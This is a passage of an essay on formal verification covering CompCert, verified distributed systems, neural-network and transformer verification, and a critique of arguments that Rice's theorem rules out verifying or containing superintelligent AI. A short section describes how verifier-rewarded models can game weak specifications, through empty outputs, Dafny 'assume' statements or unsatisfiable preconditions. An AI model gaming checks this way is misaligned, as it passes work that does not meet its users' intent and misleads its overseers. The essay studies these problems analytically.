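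The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert will compile a given program. Leroy notes that a compiler that always stops with an error message would also satisfy it. Such a compiler is sound but useless, like the verifier that outputs "unknown" on every program. Only ordinary testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

### Register allocation

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes. Each pass has its own proof, and the results combine into the theorem for the whole compiler. One pass assigns the program's variables to registers, of which a processor has only a few. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at the same time:

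```
a := input()
b := a + 1
output(b)
```

After the second line the program no longer needs a, so b can reuse its register. The proof compares each state of the original program with the corresponding state of the translated one. These states cannot agree on every variable, because b has overwritten the old value of a. The invariant therefore requires only that each variable the program may still need has its correct value in its register. Leroy found the rest of the proof routine once he had stated this invariant.

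Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is computationally hard. It amounts to colouring a graph in which each point is a variable, each colour is a register, and a line connects two variables if the program needs their values at the same time. Connected points must have different colours. CompCert uses an unverified program to search for an assignment and a small, verified checker to test the result. Compilation stops if two connected variables share a register, so an error in the search can slow the compiled code or prevent compilation, but it can't make the code incorrect.

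### CompCert's costs and assumptions

CompCert required less proof than seL4:

| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Person-years for the proof | about 20 | about 3, including the compiler |

The figures are not fully comparable, since the count for seL4 includes its general libraries. But according to Leroy, CompCert's proof was easier partly because the compiler is written in Coq's own language, a total functional language whose programs can be reasoned about directly in Coq's logic. Proofs about C code first need a formal model of C and a program logic such as Hoare's.

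On a small set of test programs, code compiled by CompCert ran 12% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC at its second level of optimisation, and more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code.

Users still have to trust Coq and the tools that turn CompCert's Coq code into an executable program. They also have to trust the parser, which reads the C text, and the assembler and linker, which produce the final machine code. Leroy considers the formal definitions of C and of the processor's language the most delicate part, since no proof can establish that they match the official C standard or the real processor.

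### The Csmith study

Two groups of researchers have tested whether verified software has fewer errors. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared their outputs. If one executable's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid constructs whose meaning C leaves open, because correct compilers can give different results for those. About 10% of its programs apparently never halted. The researchers could not decide in general whether a program would halt, so they stopped any that exceeded a time limit.

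Over three years, they reported more than 325 unknown bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One function that CompCert compiled wrongly was:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in an unverified part of CompCert that converts the C text into the form that the verified part compiles. Two other bugs arose because the formal model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler caught those two before they did harm.

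Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising passes, the part of GCC that contained most of the bugs they had located there. After CompCert's developers fixed the reported errors and extended the proof, six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no further cases of wrong code, a result that no other compiler they tested matched.

CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer opportunities for error. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CompCert's unverified parts were also fairly simple and still contained bugs. Csmith did not generate programs with recursion, strings or fractional numbers, so the study provides no evidence about such programs.

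### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes named IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers, and has a machine-checked proof that the copies remain consistent in a defined sense even if messages arrive late or in an unexpected order. The researchers read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs:

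| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on one call to the operating system to deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed if only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could make a server overwrite new data with old.

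One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a repeated request to add 1 to a counter could add 2 without violating anything that had been proved. Two of the bugs in the tools were more serious in principle, because they could make the verification process report success for an incorrect program. Both were in the scripts and other software around a proof checker, not in its core.

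The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found no protocol errors, though they looked specifically for them. They confirmed that even mature unverified systems have many such errors. Three prototypes are a small sample, and some bugs may remain undiscovered, but the pattern is clear across all 16 bugs found. Developers can therefore concentrate their tests on the code at the boundaries, which was typically only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for this purpose, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

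### Language models that write proofs

Most of the effort in seL4 and CompCert went into finding proofs, and language models may now reduce that effort. A proof checker verifies any proof a model produces, as it does with proofs produced by tactics, so nobody has to trust the model.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often models can write a program together with its proof. Each task consisted of a formal specification with gaps for the code and the proof. If the verifier rejected an attempt, the model received the error messages and could try again a fixed number of times. The results depended strongly on the language:

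| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

In Dafny, the programmer writes the invariants and an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof. Verus applies a similar method to Rust, but the model must also handle details such as integer overflow. In Lean, the model must write much more of the proof itself. On one set of Lean tasks with Hoare-style specifications, the models together solved only 7.6%.

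The best models in this test were Claude Opus 4.1 for Dafny and GPT-5 for Verus and Lean. Both date from 2025, so current models probably do better. The scores combine results from several models, and any single model would have solved fewer tasks.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) compared the three languages on classical algorithms and examined why attempts failed. In Dafny, models soon produced valid code and could use their remaining attempts to correct the invariants. In Verus, they often got stuck on syntax and types. In Lean, they frequently cited lemmas that do not exist, and the checker rejects such proofs.

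A verifier can also help train models, because it can score any number of attempts without human effort. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dafny to train smaller models for this reason. But such training rewards a model for satisfying the specification as written, which may be too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is easy. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

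Other shortcuts are easier to detect. Dafny's "assume" statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. If the claim is false, every later check passes, so a fair test has to forbid the statement. A precondition that no input satisfies has the same effect, and a model that writes its own specifications could produce one by mistake. IronFleet's missing requirement shows that experts can also verify a program against an incomplete specification.

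Even if models could write every proof, people would still have to decide what to prove. For seL4, the abstract specification took about four person-months and the proof took 20 person-years, so automating the proof would remove most of the work. The benchmarks do not show how close models are to this, because their tasks are separate, whereas seL4's 150 invariants depend on one another and had to hold across the whole kernel. Models may be better suited to repairing a proof after the program changes, since most of the old proof remains valid and the checker identifies the steps that fail.

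## Neural-network verification

The proof of seL4 relied on its designers, who understood why each part of the kernel works. Nobody understands a neural network in this way, because training sets its parameters automatically. But most networks, unlike a kernel, contain no loops, so they always halt and a proof needs no loop invariants. Questions about these networks are usually decidable, and the obstacle is the number of cases a verifier has to consider.

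### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Rice's theorem concerns languages that can express every algorithm, but a fixed network of this kind performs the same number of operations on every input and then stops. If its inputs are also bounded, a checker could in principle try them all, as with a program in a total language. There are usually far too many to try. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 values, and if each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

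A better method works even if the inputs are real numbers. A ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear function. Linear programming can then determine whether any input that produces those states violates a property made up of linear inequalities. A network with n units has at most 2^n combinations of states, so we can check every combination and always get the right answer.

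In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input violates such a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of the units that are on. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all its instances quickly.

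The problem is this hard because networks can encode logical puzzles. Suppose we want to know whether a formula such as "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" can be true. Give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. Two constructions are enough:

- ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − p) equals 1/2 only if p is exactly 0 or 1.
- 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) equals 1 if at least one of p and q is 1, and 0 if both are 0. For "not p", we use 1 − p in place of p.

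Some input gives all these expressions their required values if and only if the formula can be true. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true. This hardness result concerns the worst case, so a network trained to recognise road signs may be much easier to verify than one that encodes a formula.

### A network with two units

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2:

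```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x − 1)
y  = h1 − 2 × h2
```

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. Splitting into cases settles the question:

| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 2 − x, so at most 1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The largest possible value of y is 1, which proves the property. But a network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10^90 cases.

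Interval bounds avoid the cases by calculating a range for each value in turn, as in abstract interpretation. Here h1 lies in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1], so y lies in [−2, 2]. This range is sound but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.2. The upper bound of 2 comes from combining h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, but no single input produces both, because the first requires x = 2 and the second requires x ≤ 1.

Linear bounds preserve part of the connection between the units by expressing each bound in terms of x. Between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its ends, so h1 ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). For the second unit we need a lower bound, and h2 ≥ s(x − 1) holds for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together these give:

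y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − 2s(x − 1)

With s = 0 the right-hand side can reach 2, and with s = 1 it can reach 4. The best choice is s = 1/3, which cancels x and gives y ≤ 4/3. This is better than the interval bound but still above 1.2.

The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both units are off and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, h1 is exactly x, and choosing s = 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Two cases are enough because the linear bound covers both states of the second unit at once. In a large network, using such bounds can avoid an enormous number of cases.

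### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Katz and colleagues introduced an exact solver, Reluplex, in the same 2017 paper. It searches for an input that violates the property. At first it ignores the ReLU functions and treats each unit's input and output as separate variables. In our example, it might start from x = 0, h1 = 1.3 and h2 = 0, which gives y = 1.3. But h1 should equal ReLU(x), so Reluplex raises x to 1.3. It then has to raise h2 to 0.3, which lowers y to 0.7. Reluplex keeps making such repairs, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if it has repaired that unit too often.

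Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its lookup tables took up about two gigabytes, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible recommendations. Reluplex proved, for example, that networks do not recommend "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took hours, and other checks ended without a result. Reluplex's 2019 successor, Marabou, handles more kinds of units and can divide a problem among many processors.

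The other main family of tools calculates linear bounds layer by layer and splits cases only when the bounds are too loose. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which its developers describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It adjusts slopes such as s in our example by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. When it splits a unit, it uses the resulting condition when calculating the bounds, and graphics processors can do this for many cases at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses an exact solver, so the two families overlap. With enough time, splitting every unit of a ReLU network would also give an exact answer.

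### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In July 2026 the organisers compared 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. α,β-CROWN won, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Marabou did not take part.

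The problems varied widely in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | sensible recommendations | 2 minutes on average |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | same label after small changes to the pixels | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | same label after small changes to the pixels | 100 seconds |
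| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 20 minutes on average |

These are the problems the organisers set, and a tool may fail to solve many of them in time. A network's size is also a poor guide to difficulty. If only one pixel of an image can change, most of a large network's units may stay in the same state throughout.

A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, lost 150 for each wrong one, and scored zero for "unknown". When a tool claimed that a property fails, the organisers could check the claim by running the network on the tool's counterexample. A wrong claim that a property holds is harder to detect, because another tool has to find a counterexample. A high rank is therefore evidence that a tool is sound, but not proof. This limitation matters for vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with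 Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. SobolBox, in twelfth place, sometimes reports that a property holds only because a search found no violations, and its developer acknowledges that such reports are unsound.

### Transformers and inputs of any length

Language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in the text, the network's attention layers score other positions and combine information from them according to these scores. Most models use softmax attention, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In theory, a transformer can accept text of any length, so it may have infinitely many possible inputs.

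Researchers usually study whether a transformer accepts any input at all. This covers many verification questions, since one can often build a transformer that accepts exactly the inputs on which another one violates its specification. The answer depends on the mathematical model of a transformer:

| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Input of at most n tokens, measured against n | NP-complete |
| Input of at most n tokens, measured against the number of digits in n | NEXP-complete |
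| Any input length, fixed-precision numbers | decidable, at least NEXP-hard |
| Any input length, unique hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any input length, softmax attention, finite but unbounded precision | undecidable |

NEXP is like NP except that checking a proof may take exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm is fast on every instance of a problem that is hard for either class, but they only conjecture this for NP-complete problems.

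Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved the first three results in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). The two completeness results assume that the class of transformers is expressive enough. If the input length is limited, a machine can try every input, whatever the transformer's details. Fixed-precision numbers have a similar effect because they can represent positions with only finitely many values, which eventually repeat.

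Unique hard attention means that each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them are equivalent, meaning that they accept the same inputs. Their proof uses transformers that accept only very long inputs. For example, a small transformer can check that an input has this form:

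```
0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b# ... #1111b#
```

The transformer checks that each four-digit binary number is one larger than the previous one. An accepted input must therefore contain all 16 numbers. By arranging such sequences in rows, Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n. For n = 9, that is more tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe.

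I think this limits what the result implies for real language models, which can read only a fixed number of tokens and so could never receive the inputs the proof depends on. The first row of the table is more relevant to these models, and the result there is already discouraging.

"Finite but unbounded precision" means that each run uses numbers with finitely many digits, but longer inputs may use longer numbers. The transformer can then distinguish positions in an input of any length, which lets an accepted input encode a puzzle of unlimited size. Sälzer and colleagues used this to prove undecidability for a form of hard attention, even if the number of digits grows only logarithmically with input length. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that extends undecidability to softmax attention, even for transformers without numbers that encode positions.

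Tools can still succeed on particular cases. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, studied C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets match by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. Even the question of whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one input is undecidable. Jiang and colleagues translated C-RASP programs into a form that existing model checkers can check, and their tool needed at most 300 seconds per benchmark to learn and verify a program. But the tool learns programs from examples, not from a transformer's weights, so its proofs apply only to those programs and not to any trained transformer.

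### What Turing-completeness assumes

Researchers have also proved that transformers are Turing-complete, which seems to bring Rice's theorem back. In these proofs, the transformer writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reads them back. The text serves as the tape of a Turing machine. For this to work for every algorithm, the proofs need several assumptions that a real model does not meet:

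- **Context.** The transformer can read back a text of unlimited length, or the proof uses a different transformer for each maximum length.
- **Precision.** In many of the proofs, the numbers inside the transformer gain digits as the text grows.
- **Steps.** The transformer can generate as many tokens as the computation needs.

Qian Li and Yuyi Wang showed in 2025 that the numbers need not grow if the context window can grow. But in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues proved that one fixed model of a common transformer design, with finite precision, is not Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought. It cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Its position codes repeat on long inputs, and some attention weights become so small that they round to 0.

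Unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues also showed that if an input has n tokens and the transformer has L layers, changing one token before the last changes the final output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the transformer. This limit approaches 0 as n grows. In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the answer however long the expression is. The transformer therefore cannot always give its chosen token a fixed lead over the alternatives.

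A single call to a deployed language model uses fixed weights and fixed-precision numbers, and its context length and number of output tokens are limited. It therefore always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, even counting the random numbers used to choose tokens, so every question about its outputs is decidable in principle. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one.

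An agent calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory and tools, so a proof about one call does not cover everything the agent may do over thousands of calls. Qiao and colleagues proved that agents built from finite-precision transformers are Turing-complete if their memory is unlimited. A real agent's memory is finite, but as with ordinary computers, this makes verification little easier in practice. The distinction between a single call and an agent also matters for arguments that alignment is undecidable.

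### How large a transformer can tools verify?

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies computed values together. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product cannot exceed either one. The smaller of the two is a tighter upper bound than always using q or always using k, but it is not linear, so a verifier cannot easily carry it through later layers.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrite the smaller of two values, q and k, as q − ReLU(q − k). This lets them use the established linear bounds for ReLU, which give the upper bound (1 − s)q + sk for any s between 0 and 1. Their tool, BuFFeT, searches for the best values of s, much as α,β-CROWN does.

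Researchers tested BuFFeT on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, the tool looked for the largest change to one word that provably leaves the classification the same. The change applies to the list of numbers that represents the word, so a large enough range of changes may include some of its synonyms. On six-layer models, BuFFeT could prove that the classification stays the same for changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

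*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improved the bounds for softmax. Suppose attention takes a weighted average of the values of K tokens, and the verifier has a range for each token's score. The average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations to try. At this minimum, the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores, which gives them more weight, and the rest have their lowest possible scores. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by value and try only the K + 1 ways to split the sorted list into these two groups. For 49 tokens, this means 50 combinations instead of about 560 trillion.

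The experiments used small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. The task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones when every pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 tokens, the method proved stability for 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for standard linear bounds, but with all ten digits the share was only 1.2%.

These models are much smaller than those used as assistants. TinyBERT has about 14.5 million parameters, while GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 12,000 times as many. Their tasks are also much simpler. A verifier for TinyBERT covers changes to one word of a known sentence and a choice between two labels. An assistant receives arbitrary text and writes long answers in which each token depends on the ones before it. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that transformers remain largely out of reach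 of practical verification tools.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A property can hold for real numbers and fail on a computer. This network shows how:

```
h = ReLU(x + 100000000)
y = h − 100000000
```

If x lies between 0.5 and 1, then y = x in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5. But the numbers that the common 32-bit format can represent near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, and y is 0.

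This network is artificial, but the problem also affects ordinary ones. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard described a way to find images that fool a trained network even though an exact verifier has "proved" that no such images exist. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state that their proofs of soundness apply to real arithmetic, while most of their experiments used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A verifier can avoid the problem by including every possible rounding error in its bounds, but this makes the bounds looser. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor.

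Rounding also makes verifiers hard to compare. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification's conditions only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting a slightly different one. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the conditions exactly and calculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, they still gave the tool its points but did not penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on the details of the software.

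### What a robustness proof leaves out

Most of the image and text properties in these experiments are forms of robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. The answer can still be wrong. If a network mistakes a photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake for every similar photograph. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust but useless. A robustness proof also covers only inputs close to the chosen one, not the new images the network will process in use.

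Verifiers prove robustness because it is easy to specify. Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. ACAS Xu allows more meaningful specifications because its inputs are physical quantities, such as distance and speed. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a network uses sensor data to estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and one property requires the estimate to lie in a given range for certain inputs.

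Even if a network responds correctly to each input, the whole system may not be safe. A collision-avoidance network changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. In VNN-COMP, tools mainly verify networks on their own. Sasaki's *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* describes a separate competition in which tools verify networks together with the physical systems they control. These tools have to follow the system's motion over time, and their bounds can grow looser with every step.

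## Arguments that Rice's theorem makes AI alignment unverifiable

Alignment is a much broader goal than robustness, and is usually described as making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. Since 2021, several papers have used Rice's theorem and related results to argue that nobody can verify alignment. Most of their theorems are correct, but they concern either all possible programs or verifiers that only test a system from outside, and the papers' conclusions about AI go further than the theorems do.

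### The harming problem

The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds) as a program R. Its input D is the state of the world, and it acts on the world according to its output. Containing R means blocking it when it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires solving what they call the harming problem, with an algorithm Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D would harm humans.

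Their proof that no such algorithm exists follows the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm in place of division by zero. For any Turing machine T and input I, the program HaltHarm runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(). Running T on I cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I, so an algorithm for the harming problem would also solve the halting problem.

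To connect this result to superintelligence, they assume that because R and the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate any Turing machine and its programming language must contain an explicit operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

They also anticipate the reply that verification works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions "cannot be useful" here, because a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented the result as a proof that controlling such an AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

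### Particular programs and arbitrary inputs

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that engineers need to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. It accepts that complex AI systems may remain hard to predict in practice.

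Others have made the same point. The forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* began with the claim that one AI agent could not reliably determine another's decision-making from its source code. One respondent, who co-wrote the CSER reply, answered that this reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can prove anything about any program. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof covers only arbitrary programs.

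The reply is correct but incomplete. HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and the proof varies only its inputs, T and I. So even for one fixed program, it can be undecidable which inputs lead to harm.

For a fixed program, we can instead ask whether any input leads to harm. For HaltHarm the answer is yes, because T may be a machine that halts immediately. If we delete the call to HarmHumans(), the remaining program can still simulate every Turing machine, but none of its inputs leads to harm, because it cannot affect the world. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this fact in their proof. A claim about all inputs of a universal program can therefore have a short proof if the program's effects are confined. The proof of seL4 is a practical example, since it covers any program that a user might run on the kernel.

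If no input makes R cause harm, an algorithm that always outputs "no harm" solves the harming problem for R. The problem can be undecidable for a fixed R only if some inputs lead to harm. Developers who want a safe system are therefore trying to build an R for which the problem is trivial, and the hard part is proving that they have succeeded.

An explicit HarmHumans() operation would make containment easier. A run-time monitor could let R run and stop it just before this operation, without predicting whether T halts. Real harm is harder to contain because no single instruction corresponds to it. A bank transfer may be routine or disastrous, depending on who receives the money and why. Alfonseca and colleagues set aside this specification problem by assuming that someone can express perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language.

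CSER's suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary programs has become less convincing since 2021. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, and also run code that users give them. Confinement is a better answer because it allows an AI to run such code.

### Does undecidability imply errors?

Alfonseca and colleagues infer that even in the best case, people will face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This would follow only if the verifier had to answer "harmful" or "harmless" for every machine. A sound verifier may answer "unknown", so people who run only the machines it proves harmless will never run a harmful one.

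Even for a verifier that must always choose, undecidability does not imply any fixed rate of errors. The diagonal argument shows that there are programs on which the verifier fails, but not how often they occur. In 2006 Joel Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved a result about a standard type of Turing machine whose tape ends on one side. An algorithm can decide halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows, because most random machines soon run off the end of the tape. This does not make verification easy in practice, because the programs people need to verify are not random machines.

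In the press release, co-author Iyad Rahwan also says that if the containment algorithm stops responding, its users would not know whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped in order to contain the AI. Users can solve this problem with a time limit. If the analysis has not finished within, say, an hour, they treat the answer as "unknown" and do not run the AI. Microsoft handled SLAM's unfinished checks in much the same way.

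The paper also compares superintelligence with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape before halting, among machines with the same number of states. In 2021 nobody knew which five-state machine held this record, because researchers had been unable to prove that about 40 candidates run for ever. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with far more states, would be even harder to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof checked in Coq. The six-state case may remain unsolved, since some six-state machines halt only if unsolved problems like the Collatz conjecture have a particular answer.

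But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Researchers search for busy beavers among all small machines, including those with no discernible purpose, whereas engineers can choose a design they understand. The seL4 kernel is far larger than a six-state machine, and its developers proved it correct. They wrote it in C, so using a general-purpose language does not make a program unverifiable. Still, Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the programs verified so far are small and simple compared with the tasks they have in mind, such as ending epidemics and poverty.

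### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes the more careful argument that a verifier cannot be sound, complete and tractable at once. The verifier labels each system "aligned" or "unaligned", and it is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. A verifier can have any two of these properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time. Bound propagation is sound and fast but fails to confirm some safe systems. A test with a low enough pass mark is fast and accepts every aligned system, but it also accepts misaligned ones.

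Agarwal first argues that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For Turing-complete systems, this follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal concedes that the theorem does not cover language models with a fixed context and finite precision, and relies instead on the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks. If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, this establishes the trilemma for such networks.

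But Agarwal's claim that this hardness holds for every non-trivial alignment property is too strong. For example, having a positive output on input 0 is a non-trivial semantic property of a network, and a verifier can check it by running the network once.

Agarwal's other theorem states that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A fast verifier can run the system on only a limited number of inputs. For any such set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. The verifier must give both the same label, so it either accepts the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

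This reasoning is correct for a verifier that can only run the system, but Agarwal's definitions also let it read the system's parameters. In the paper's own example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input exceeds θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these two values, so tests that miss this range cannot distinguish them. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and tractable, so the theorem is false for verifiers that can read the parameters.

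Agarwal also claims that this limit would remain even if NP-complete problems had fast algorithms. But a verifier could then read a ReLU network's weights and quickly decide whether any input violates a linear property. Verifying a network from its weights is hard because of the amount of computation required, not a lack of evidence.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved this property for a box covering 49% of the region, but not for boxes covering 64% or more. The limit on testing, which Agarwal blames, cannot explain the failure, because interval bounds cover infinitely many inputs at once. The bounds are loose for large boxes, but a tool could divide the region into smaller ones. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points. If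 it violates the property somewhere in the region, no sound verifier can prove the property for the whole region.

I think the second theorem is still useful as a statement about testing, since developers assess today's AI systems mainly through tests. Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims a system is safe specify which of the three properties they have given up and which inputs the claim covers. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. The company measured this on its own set of prompts, so the figure may not hold for other prompts.

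### A guarantee for every finite machine

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that undecidability still applies if a guarantee has to hold on every possible finite machine, even though the finiteness of real machines seems to remove it. He directs this argument at Melo and colleagues, who propose building AI only from machines that halt.

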